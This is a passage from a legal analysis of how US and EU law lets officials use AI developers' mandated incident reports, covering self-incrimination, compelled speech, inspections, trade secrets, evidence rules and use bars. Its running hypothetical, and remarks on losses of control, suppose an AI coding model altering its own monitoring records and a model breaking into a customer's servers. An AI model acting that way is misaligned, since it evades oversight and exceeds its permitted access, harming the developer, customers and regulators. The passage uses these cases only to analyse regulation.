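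Ward refused to pay, arguing that the government had forced him to incriminate himself. A jury found that his site had spilled the oil, and the trial judge cut the penalty to $250 because the spill was small and Ward had cleaned it up diligently. An appeals court then ruled for Ward, finding the penalty punitive enough for the Fifth Amendment to apply.

In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. It first found, easily, that Congress had meant the penalty to be civil, because Congress had called it a "civil penalty" and placed it next to a separate criminal penalty for failing to report. The Court then asked whether the penalty was so punitive in purpose or effect that it was really criminal, and required "the clearest proof" of that. It used a list of seven considerations, such as whether a sanction restrains the person and whether it is excessive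 for its non-punitive purpose. The only one that helped Ward was that an 1899 statute already made the same conduct a crime. The Court thought this was weak evidence, because Congress had put the two penalties in separate laws 70 years apart.

The spill law's use-immunity clause barred prosecutors from using Ward's notification, or information they obtained by exploiting it, against him in any criminal case except one for perjury or a false statement. The clause didn't mention civil penalties. This immunity helped the government in court, because Ward couldn't argue that paying the penalty would expose him to a later conviction based on his own report. Congress narrowed the clause in 1990. It now protects only natural persons, not companies, and no longer covers evidence derived from the notification.

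Justice Stevens dissented. He thought the penalty was meant to punish, because it depended on the gravity of the spill and the owner's culpability rather than on the cost of cleanup. Since the Coast Guard had to impose a penalty for every spill, he concluded that the duty to report was a form of compelled self-incrimination. He would have barred the government from using Ward's report to set the penalty, but would still have let it use the report to recover cleanup costs, because he regarded that as regulation rather than punishment.

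On either view, an official could probably use an individual's report in a civil order restricting a dangerous model. Such an order is meant to prevent harm, so it is more like the clean-up costs than the fine. One of the seven considerations favours the developer, because the order restrains what the developer may do. However, in *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Court treated an order excluding bankers from their industry as civil, though it was a severe restraint.

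Officials couldn't rely on *Ward* if they wanted to imprison someone. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to ten years in prison for wilfully violating an order. If prosecutors charged an executive with this, she could object to their using a statement that the law had compelled her personally to make, and *Byers* would be the closest precedent. Her company couldn't object to the use of its own report.

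### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, the government must show that it is pursuing a compelling interest by narrow means, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Courts apply a more lenient test to some mandatory business disclosures.

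The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. It held that a state may require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

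*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. It also wrote that it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Governments defending AI reporting laws would rely heavily on that sentence.

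*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more worrying for them, because it concerned reports to a regulator. California required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's Attorney General on their terms of service. A company had to say whether and how it defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts it had flagged or acted on in each. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment. California had argued that it was only asking for transparency, but the court applied strict scrutiny because the reports weren't advertising and made companies express views on contested political questions.

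The strongest defense of an AI reporting law is that it covers a different subject. X Corp. had to describe how it judged other people's speech on divisive subjects, while the engineer's company describes a fault in its own product when it reports that its model altered some records. Under *X Corp.*, though, a state can't assume that courts will treat a required report leniently just because the state calls it a transparency measure.

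### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceXAI, is asking the Ninth Circuit to extend this protection to AI disclosures. It sued over California's AB 2013, which, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind generative AI systems available to Californians. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law while the case continues, xAI argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, took its property and was too vague.

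Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction in March 2026. He wrote that the company had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim, but not a likelihood (MLex, 2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reported that he treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under his ruling, xAI could still win later with better evidence.

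The main issue on appeal is which test the court should apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny and also argues that California is discriminating against its viewpoint, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. California wants the most lenient test, saying that consumers need accurate information to choose products. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports California, similarly arguing that governments should have room to require accurate commercial information.

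At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They cited recent Ninth Circuit rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

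Transformer warned that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Such a ruling from the Ninth Circuit could indeed threaten SB 53, but it wouldn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The court could also rule narrowly, on the ground that AB 2013 serves consumers poorly, and that ruling would have little bearing on a law meant to prevent mass deaths.

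A win for California might not settle much for SB 53 either, because the lenient test could cover a dataset summary without covering a company's opinion about whether its model might help to kill 50 people. The summary describes what the company has already done, and someone with access to its files could check it.

### Is an incident count "factual and uncontroversial"?

Suppose a state required the engineer's company to report how many times its models had altered monitoring records in the last quarter, and the answer was four. This looks like the easiest kind of disclosure to defend, because an auditor can compare the number with the logs and the company doesn't have to say whether four is alarming.

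The company could object that a count depends on how the category is defined, as with OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit blocked the required numbers along with the required definitions. A state could make the same mistake with AI by asking companies to count "irresponsible" or "politically biased" outputs.

A statute can define a category of facts to report without making the company endorse anything. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule requiring phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in certain ways might expose them to more radio waves than federal guidelines allow. The court held that a fact doesn't become controversial merely because people can connect it to a controversial issue. On that reasoning, the state could require a count of altered records even though people disagree strongly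 about AI risk.

SB 53's incident reports are slightly harder to defend than this example because, when a model deceives, the company has to judge whether the conduct demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A state could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to report every case in which a model interfered with its monitor, and having state officials decide which ones matter.

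### Is a forecast of catastrophic risk?

SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in transparency reports. A state can argue that even these summaries are factual. The statement "we assessed the risk and judged it low" is true as long as the company did both, even if the judgment was wrong. The company also chooses its own methods and words. Securities law similarly requires companies to describe the main risks to their business, and courts haven't treated that requirement as an ordinary violation of free speech.

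The objection is that the company must form and publish an opinion it might prefer not to give. A developer that regards AI catastrophe as science fiction must still discuss its products in the state's terms, as possible causes of mass death. Experts disagree about these risks, and nobody can check a forecast of them against existing records.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions support the objection. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the court blocked a required warning that glyphosate, a common weedkiller, was known to cause cancer. One international agency had classified it as a probable cause, but most regulators disagreed, so the court held that the warning wasn't purely factual and uncontroversial. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a requirement for online businesses to assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful content and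 to plan how to reduce that risk. California would have kept those assessments confidential, so making reports confidential probably isn't enough to overcome the objection.

Neither case decides the question for AI. The weedkiller companies had to repeat the state's conclusion, while an AI developer reports its own. The child-safety assessments were about harmful content, which made the law look like indirect censorship, but a report on whether a model can take over a server has much less to do with anyone's ideas.

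A state has a good chance of defending a duty to summarize tests and conclusions, especially if the court applies intermediate scrutiny and accepts that the state needs the information to prevent deaths. A duty to give a probability of catastrophe would be harder to defend because it would compel companies to express an opinion many of them don't hold. The test results behind that probability would also usually be more useful to an official.

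These arguments concern compelling a report, but the First Amendment hardly limits an official's use of a statement as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent, and a civil regulator can likewise quote a system card to show what a model can do. The developer would have a good First Amendment claim only if the official restricted the model to punish the developer for its views. That would be possible if, for example, the Commerce Department acted against a developer that had criticized the government while ignoring similar findings about its competitors.

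### Inspections

The Court also held in *Hale* that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects companies. But the amendment does little to stop a state from requiring a written report. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand special reports on whether salt producers were obeying an earlier order. The demand had to be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. A form that asks for an incident's date and a short description easily meets those conditions.

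Inspecting a developer's logs raises a different issue from requiring reports. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a rule that let police inspect their guest registers on demand, with up to six months in jail for refusing. The Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. The ruling left in place the duty to keep the registers, which the owners hadn't challenged.

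After reading the engineer's report, an official could therefore demand the logs with a subpoena that the company could contest, but usually couldn't walk in and copy them. Exceptions exist for emergencies and for a few closely regulated industries. The Court had recognized only four such industries, including mining and firearms dealing, and AI development probably hasn't been regulated for long enough to qualify. The main drawback for the official is delay. The Court noted that officers who suspect a hotel owner will tamper with the register in the meantime can guard it until the hearing. An official might need a similar measure for logs that a model has already learned to rewrite.

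### Trade secrets

Developers also say disclosure laws take their property. xAI told the trial court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" its trade secrets and force it to share valuable data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). PPC Land reported that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but held that xAI hadn't identified its own specifically enough.

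The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the EPA health and safety data before they could sell their products. The agency could publish much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it breaks a promise to keep them secret, such as the one the law contained between 1972 and 1978. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after 1978, when the law allowed disclosure, because it had known the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell.

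AI developers would answer with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for a grower's property. The Court distinguished Monsanto's case partly because pesticides are dangerous, whereas raisins are "a healthy snack". A state would argue that a model able to help someone make a nerve agent is more like a pesticide. That comparison is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, and many frontier models fit both descriptions.

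The dispute matters less for mandated self-reports than for AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from public documents and exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. An official who reads a confidential report to decide whether to restrict the developer's model doesn't reveal its trade secrets to anyone else. If the state did leak them, the usual remedy would be money, so the developer couldn't expect a court to cancel the restriction because of the leak.

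### Which limits could stop a restriction?

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce used the FRONTIER Act to order the engineer's company to stop using its coding model because of what the company had reported. The company's best constitutional argument would probably be a due process claim, such as the lack of a prompt hearing, because that would challenge the order itself. The company couldn't invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. The Fourth Amendment would help only if officials had gone beyond the report and seized logs unlawfully, and a trade-secret claim would at most bring compensation.

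The First Amendment claim is harder to assess, because winning it might not protect the model from regulatory action. A court could forbid the government to demand more forecasts but still let the Secretary rely on one already submitted. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence from a civil deportation hearing. It said that presumably no one would use the exclusionary rule to stop an agency from ordering repairs at a leaking hazardous-waste dump. That was a Fourth Amendment case, and courts might treat compelled speech differently, but a judge would probably be just as reluctant to make an official ignore evidence of a continuing danger.

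A developer might also argue that the order restricts speech directly, because federal appeals courts have treated publishing source code as a form of expression. This argument would be stronger against a ban on publishing a model's weights than against an order to stop running a coding model in-house. The developer could make it whether the Secretary had learned of the danger from the company's report, an outside laboratory or a newspaper.

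## When does the law treat a report as proof, and when does it forbid its use?

The Constitution mostly lets legislatures decide what officials may do with a mandated self-report, and US statutes differ greatly. Under the Clean Water Act, a refinery's report can be conclusive proof that the refinery broke the law. Under the federal cyber-incident law, no government may regulate a company using information obtained only from that company's report. The AI laws are closest to the ordinary rule, under which a report is evidence that the company may dispute. They keep incident reports from the public but don't stop officials from using them.

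The table runs from the worst rule for a reporting company to the best.

| Rule | In a private lawsuit | In a regulator's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discharge reports, Clean Water Act (Ninth Circuit) | Proves the violation; no excuse for sampling error | The same |
| Ordinary rule of evidence | Usable against the company, which may dispute it | The same |
| Makers of medical devices and consumer products | Often usable, but filing doesn't concede fault or defect | The same |
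| Railway accident reports | Barred from damages suits over the accident | Usable |
| Cyber-incident reports (CIRCIA) | Barred | Barred as evidence; no regulation based solely on the report, with exceptions |

### Discharge reports

A company that releases waste water into a river or bay needs a permit that limits how much of each pollutant it may discharge. The company must test the waste water itself and report the results to the regulator at set intervals, often monthly. Whoever signs the report certifies under penalty of law that, to the best of their knowledge, it is true, accurate and complete.

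Union Oil ran a refinery on San Pablo Bay, in California. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, counted 76 permit violations in the refinery's reports for 1979 to 1983. It sued in 1984 under the Act, which lets citizens enforce permits. Union Oil blamed about fifty of the violations on unusually heavy rain. It also argued that some results were wrong because of sampling errors, and that the water had been within the limits. After a five-day trial, the district judge excused all 76 violations.

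In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (1987), the Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judge on 74 alleged permit violations and sent two others back for more fact-finding. The court rejected rain as an excuse, mainly because Union Oil's permit didn't allow for it and the company should have asked for a change to the permit before anyone sued. Union Oil blamed sampling error for seven of the violations, but the court held that a company "may not impeach its own reports by showing sampling error".

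The court reasoned that Congress wanted enforcement to depend on a few simple facts, without long disputes over laboratory work. It also reasoned that suing would be a big risk for citizen groups if a company could rebut its own published figures with evidence only it had. The court's most important reason was that accepting the excuse would reward companies for sloppy testing.

The Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 1988 because it had just held, in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), that citizens can't sue under the Act over wholly past violations. The Ninth Circuit reinstated its decision that July, but the Sierra Club now had to prove that violations were continuing or likely to recur, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Co. of Cal* (1988). The group's lawyer told the Associated Press that the company had admitted numerous recent violations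 in its own monitoring report, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Appeals Court Reinstates Decision That Union Oil Co. Violated Clean Water Laws* (1988). In December, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, the district court held that a violation is ongoing if the company has exceeded the same limit again, or if the violation recurs and the company hasn't completely removed the cause.

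Courts disagree about sampling error. In *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, let a steelmaker argue that laboratory mistakes had made its discharges look worse than they were. The court reasoned that the Clean Water Act punishes excessive pollution, and a reporting mistake does not add to pollution.

The Ninth Circuit's rule would be hard to apply to AI. A court can compare a refinery's reported figure with the limit in its permit, but no US law limits a frontier model's capabilities. The nearest equivalent is a capability threshold in the developer's own safety framework. Capability tests are also much less standardized than water tests, so a rule against correcting reported results would leave more mistakes uncorrected.

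The duty to report also differs. A refinery has to file its results whether they are good or bad, while the engineer's company has to file only if it decides that its coding model's conduct was a critical safety incident. If the law treated that filing as proof against the company, the company would have a strong reason to decide that the conduct didn't qualify.

### A party's own statement

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's own statement isn't hearsay when the opposing party offers it. When the party is a company, the rule also covers statements by people it authorized to speak, and statements employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked there. The rule applies even if the statement didn't hurt the company when it was made, or the speaker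 lacked firsthand knowledge.

In a federal lawsuit, the incident report and the engineer's message to her manager about the altered records could therefore both be used against her company. California's courts are stricter about employees' statements, generally requiring that the speaker had authority to speak for the company, which an ordinary engineer may lack. The report would still be admissible there because the company itself filed it.

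Unlike Union Oil, the developer could dispute what it had reported. It might call a witness to testify that the logs were incomplete, or that further tests found a harmless cause. An admission in a formal court pleading, by contrast, generally binds the party for the rest of the case.

The rule applies only when a report is used against the company that made it. A company that offers its own reassuring report to prove that its model is safe faces a hearsay objection. It could try the exception for routine business records, but in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court refused to apply that exception to a train driver's account of a crossing accident, because the railway had collected the account mainly for use in lawsuits rather than for running trains, even though it did so routinely. If a developer's lawyers help write an incident report, the developer should expect the same objection.

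Rule 407 also gives a company some protection for repairs. A plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. If the company reported that it had since moved its monitoring records to a separate server, a judge might remove that sentence before a jury saw the report. Most federal courts don't extend the rule to a company's analysis of what went wrong, so the rest of the report would usually stay in.

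These rules matter mainly in court. The Administrative Procedure Act lets officials at a federal agency hearing receive almost any relevant document, including hearsay. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore consider a developer's report under the FRONTIER Act even without Rule 801.

### No-admission clauses

Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Under the FDA's rule, 21 CFR 803.16, a manufacturer may deny that its report is an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused the event. Under a similar Consumer Product Safety Commission rule, 16 CFR 1115.12, a company that reports a possible hazard may at the same time deny that its product is defective or dangerous.

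These clauses protect a company from the argument that reporting shows it believed its product was at fault, but the facts in the report may still be usable. If a heater company reports that 12 heaters caught fire and denies any defect, a plaintiff may still be able to use the report to show that the company knew about the fires. The Commission can also use it to start the process of ordering a recall.

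Hospitals get stronger protection than manufacturers. Congress requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but it barred the use of those reports in civil suits between private parties unless whoever made the report knew it contained false information. So if a faulty pump injures a patient, she generally can't use the hospital's report in her lawsuit, but she may be able to use the manufacturer's.

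SB 53 has no such clause in its incident-reporting rules, and a developer might need one more than a heater company does. Developers must state on California's incident form why an incident qualifies, so the engineer's company would have to explain why the altered records demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. It couldn't report the facts while denying that they show one. It could add a disclaimer, but a prosecutor or plaintiff would quote the company's reasons alongside it.

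New York may have considered something similar for one type of case. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she issued a memo that mentioned incident reports on modified models, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read the memo as letting developers qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties controlled. But a signing memo isn't a statute, and the New York State Senate's later amendment replaced the whole article, so a developer could rely on this protection only if the new text contains it.

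### Railway accidents

Railways report their accidents to the US Department of Transportation every month. Under 49 U.S.C. 20903, no part of such a report may be used "in a civil action for damages resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". An injured passenger can question the driver and obtain the train's data recorder, but can't show the jury the railway's report.

Congress barred the report's use only in suits for damages over past harm. The department can still rely on it to prevent further harm, either when it seeks a penalty or when it investigates whether to use its emergency power to restrict a dangerous railway operation.

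A similar rule for AI would have stopped Hugging Face from using a mandated report by OpenAI to win compensation for the July attack. It wouldn't have stopped California from using the report to seek an injunction, because an injunction isn't damages. It probably wouldn't have stopped the state from using the report to support its request for civil penalties either.

### Cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) protects reporting companies more than any of these other laws does. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which uses them to help victims and warn other companies.

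Under section 681e in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, no federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate a company, including through enforcement actions, using information about an incident "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency". A separate clause bars the report itself from being used as evidence in any court or before any regulator, along with drafts, messages and other records the company created only to prepare it. Nobody can sue a company just for filing a report, and the reports are exempt from federal and state public-records laws.

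Congress made several exceptions to the use bar or limited what it covers:

- A regulator may use the information if it expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Otherwise a regulator that spared companies a second form would lose information it used to get.
- Agencies may use what they learn from reports to write general rules on the security of information systems.
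- The government may use a report to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, or to prosecute crimes arising from the incident, such as the hacking itself.
- Officials may use information that CISA had to subpoena.

The subpoena exception gives companies a reason to report promptly. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it first asks for information, and the company's answer gets the same protection as a report. If the company doesn't answer properly within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena. The director may then pass the results to the Attorney General or a federal regulator, who can use them to prosecute the company or take enforcement action.

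CISA must also share reports within 24 hours with the federal agencies responsible for each sector. An official at one of those agencies could therefore read that a power company had ignored a known flaw for a year, yet be unable to use that report as grounds for acting against the company.

It is unclear how the use bar applies in an emergency. The government may use a report to respond to a specific threat of death, but it may not regulate the reporting company using information it has only from that report. A warning to other companies clearly satisfies both rules. Ordering the reporting company to shut down a system looks like regulation, even if the purpose is to save lives. A court might allow the order on the ground that Congress wouldn't have wanted officials to stand by, but the text of the bar has no exception for emergencies.

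CIRCIA's bar would be a serious problem in a law meant to support restrictions on AI models. If Congress added it to the FRONTIER Act, and the Secretary of Commerce knew about the altered records only from the company's filing, the company could argue that any emergency order was illegal. The Secretary would need another source, such as a whistleblower or an outside assessor. The bar makes more sense for cyber incidents, where the reporting company is usually the victim, than for AI developers, which report on their own models.

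Mandatory reporting under CIRCIA hasn't begun. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version. It then aimed for May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, and the rule's final provisions and effective date were still unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

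Large AI developers may have to report under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, because information technology is one of the 16 sectors it covers. If thieves stole a model's weights in 2028 and the FRONTIER Act were law by then, the developer would probably have to report to both CISA and the Commerce Department. Commerce could use the report it received directly, because the ban on regulatory use applies to information obtained solely through the filing with CISA.

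### Secrecy and sharing under the AI laws

California's public-records exemption covers incident reports, internal-use summaries, and reports from employees whom SB 53 protects as whistleblowers, so a journalist can't use the public-records law to get them. But the exemption doesn't mention evidence, penalties or restrictions, so it doesn't bar their use in a case against the company.

Under SB 53's sharing rules, which Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employee reports to other agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must limit access to those to "personnel with a specific need to know".

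Where the company reports the altered records could therefore matter a great deal. If it files an incident report, Cal OES can clearly send that report to the Attorney General. If it mentions the records only in a quarterly summary, Cal OES would have to argue that the Attorney General's staff have a need to know. That argument is reasonable, since the Attorney General enforces the law, but the company could reply that the Legislature chose to authorize sharing for incident reports and not for summaries.

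New York favors sharing more than California does. Its office must consider sending incident reports or summaries to the state Attorney General where appropriate, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The office may, but need not, weigh the same risks as California. A report stays exempt from New York's public-records law after the office passes it to another government body. The office's anonymized yearly summary, due from 2028, may also recommend changes to the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

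In Illinois, the Attorney General, who can sue developers, receives their incident reports directly. He is therefore one of the first to read them, and no agency has to decide whether to involve him.

Secrecy is harder to guarantee once a state sends a report to a federal agency, because the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply instead of the state's public-records exemptions. The Act's exemption for confidential commercial information would probably cover much of an incident report, but the agency might have to defend each redaction in court.

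The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would expressly exempt outside assessors' reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, but not developers' incident reports or internal-use summaries. The Under Secretary would have to let only staff with a need to know see those developer filings. State attorneys general who opted in to receive both the incident reports and the summaries could also sue developers for penalties and injunctions under the bill's reporting provisions, and the bill doesn't bar them from using the filings as evidence.

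An emergency order could also make part of a confidential report public. The Secretary would have to publish every final order with the facts supporting it, redacting trade secrets and sensitive security details. Congress would get a copy within three days. If the engineer's report were the main basis for the order, readers could probably learn that the model had altered monitoring records without seeing the report.

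California lets developers comply with a federal incident-reporting law instead of the state's own reporting requirements if Cal OES has designated that law as having substantially equivalent or stricter standards. The federal law needn't require a report to California. If it doesn't, the state might depend on a federal agency for the information, and any federal limits on sharing or using it would affect California too.

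### When the statute is silent

Neither SB 53's reporting rules nor the FRONTIER Act forbids using a report against the developer that filed it, or says that a report is not an admission. New York and Illinois seem to follow California on this. A developer might argue that by promising to keep its report confidential, the government also promised not to use the report against it. US courts usually reject such arguments. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a university tried to withhold confidential peer reviews from an agency investigating discrimination. The Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for them, partly because Congress had extended the discrimination law to universities without providing one.

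California is even stricter. Under its Evidence Code, courts generally can't create new privileges, so a company needs to find one in a statute or the Constitution. The state can sometimes refuse to disclose information it received in confidence if secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. Because that privilege belongs to the government, it might help Cal OES keep the engineer's report from a private plaintiff, but it wouldn't let her company stop the Attorney General from using the report.

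The railway and cyber laws show that Congress and state legislatures know how to write these protections. In *United States v. Ward*, the immunity clause covered criminal cases, and the Supreme Court let the government use the report to impose a civil penalty. A judge would probably conclude that legislators would have expressly barred civil use of AI reports if they had wanted to.

### Getting the same facts by subpoena

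Even a use bar protects much less than it seems to, because most of the evidence exists before anyone writes the report. The engineer's logs, her messages to colleagues and the ticket she opened on Monday morning are ordinary business records. Under CIRCIA, a company can't withhold records like these just because it later used them to prepare its report. Sending everything through lawyers wouldn't protect the logs either, because the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege covers communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts.

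A regulator may also be able to obtain the company's copy of a report if a statute restricts only the agency that received it. In the late 1950s, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating acquisitions by St. Regis, a paper company, and demanded the company's copies of its reports to the Census Bureau. Federal law barred the bureau from using such reports for anything but statistics. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this law restricted the bureau and didn't protect the company's copies. Congress extended the protection to company copies the following year.

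A report's legal protection can also depend on which agency holds the copy and why. Congress barred litigants in damages suits from using data that governments collect for a federal road-safety programme. After Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash in Washington State, he sought accident reports for the intersection. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the bar protected copies that the county's public works department had collected for the programme, but not a sheriff's copies made for ordinary police work. If an AI developer sends the same account to a regulator and to the police, the law could similarly protect only one copy.

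The question is harder if officials ask for the logs only because they have read the report. In criminal cases, use immunity covers this situation. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors must show that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the compelled testimony. CIRCIA's use bar doesn't mention evidence derived from a report. Read literally, it would let a regulator use facts from subpoenaed logs, because those facts no longer come solely from the report. The company could answer that opening an investigation because of the report is itself a forbidden regulatory use. A legislature that wants to avoid this dispute should say whether regulators may use a report as a lead.

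Officials face no such obstacle under the AI laws. California's Attorney General can read an incident report, then subpoena the logs for the dates and model it describes. A subpoena this specific should work better than a broad one, because the company can't easily claim not to know which records he wants. He still needs the company to comply, and he has accused OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with already public material.

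The FRONTIER Act does not expressly give the Under Secretary subpoena power, but it provides other ways to get the evidence. The Under Secretary could make rules requiring incident reports to include more information, possibly relevant logs. For the very largest developers, the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could also ask for the outside assessor's full report and supporting materials.

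## What limits does European law set?

Under EU law, a company has to hand over facts and documents about its own conduct, however damaging, but the European Commission can't force it to confess that it broke the law. The EU courts developed this rule in cartel cases, and it probably applies to the AI Act too. The rule can help a developer that faces a fine, but it does much less for one that faces an order to withdraw a model, because the Commission can usually justify that order without a confession.

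### Facts and confessions

In the 1980s the Commission suspected several plastics makers of fixing prices. It ordered one of them, the French chemical company Orkem, to answer a list of questions, and Orkem asked the Court of Justice to annul the order. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court held that companies have no general right to silence. The Commission could ask when the producers had met and who had attended. It could also demand documents, even if it used them to prove the cartel. But it couldn't compel answers that "might involve an admission" of an infringement that the Commission had to prove. The Court therefore struck out a request for details of "every step or concerted measure" taken to support price rises, since an answer would have conceded that the producers had acted together.

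Suppose the engineer's company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells a model in Europe that breaks into a customer's servers. The Code gives the company five days to report this. The Commission suspects that it waited three weeks, and asks two questions:

1. On which dates did the model enter the customer's servers, and who at your company received the alerts? Please attach the logs.
2. Why did you decide not to report the breach in time?

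The company must answer the first question, even if the dates and names make it look bad. It can refuse to answer the second, because any explanation would concede that the report was late. Refusing may not help it much, though, because the Commission could instead ask when the company first learned that its model was involved. That is a question of fact, and the answer alone might prove the delay.

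A lower EU court set much the same limit in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke v Commission* (2001). The Commission had asked a company for the dates, places and participants of meetings between steel tube producers. Where the company had no documents about a meeting, it also had to describe the meeting's purpose and what the participants had decided. The court upheld the factual questions and annulled the demand for descriptions. It added that a company that hands over facts can still dispute the Commission's interpretation of them later. The engineer's company, for example, would have to disclose that its model altered monitoring records, but could still argue that its safeguards were adequate.

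The *Orkem* rule protects only compelled answers. The same court wrote in *Dalmine v Commission* (2004), as reproduced by Lexploria, that a company has a right to silence only where it must answer or face a penalty. A developer therefore can't use the rule to keep its own blog post or the voluntary parts of a system card out of a case.

An information request under the AI Act probably involves enough compulsion for *Orkem* to apply. *Article 91* requires each request to state the fines for bad answers, and Article 101 allows a fine for not complying.

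It is less clear how a company would enforce this right. Orkem could go straight to court because the Commission had issued a formal decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page reproduces a passage of the Act under which the Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions, but Article 91 provides for "requests", which may not count as decisions. A company might therefore have to refuse an improper question and then contest the fine. But it has a good argument that it can sue earlier, because a request that exposes it to a fine affects its legal position, whatever the Commission calls the request.

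Legislators wrote the *Orkem* rule into the preamble of the EU's 2003 regulation on cartel investigations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which contains the procedural rules for general-purpose AI models, has nothing similar. The omission probably doesn't remove the right, because the Court based it on a general principle of EU law rather than on any one regulation.

### Individuals

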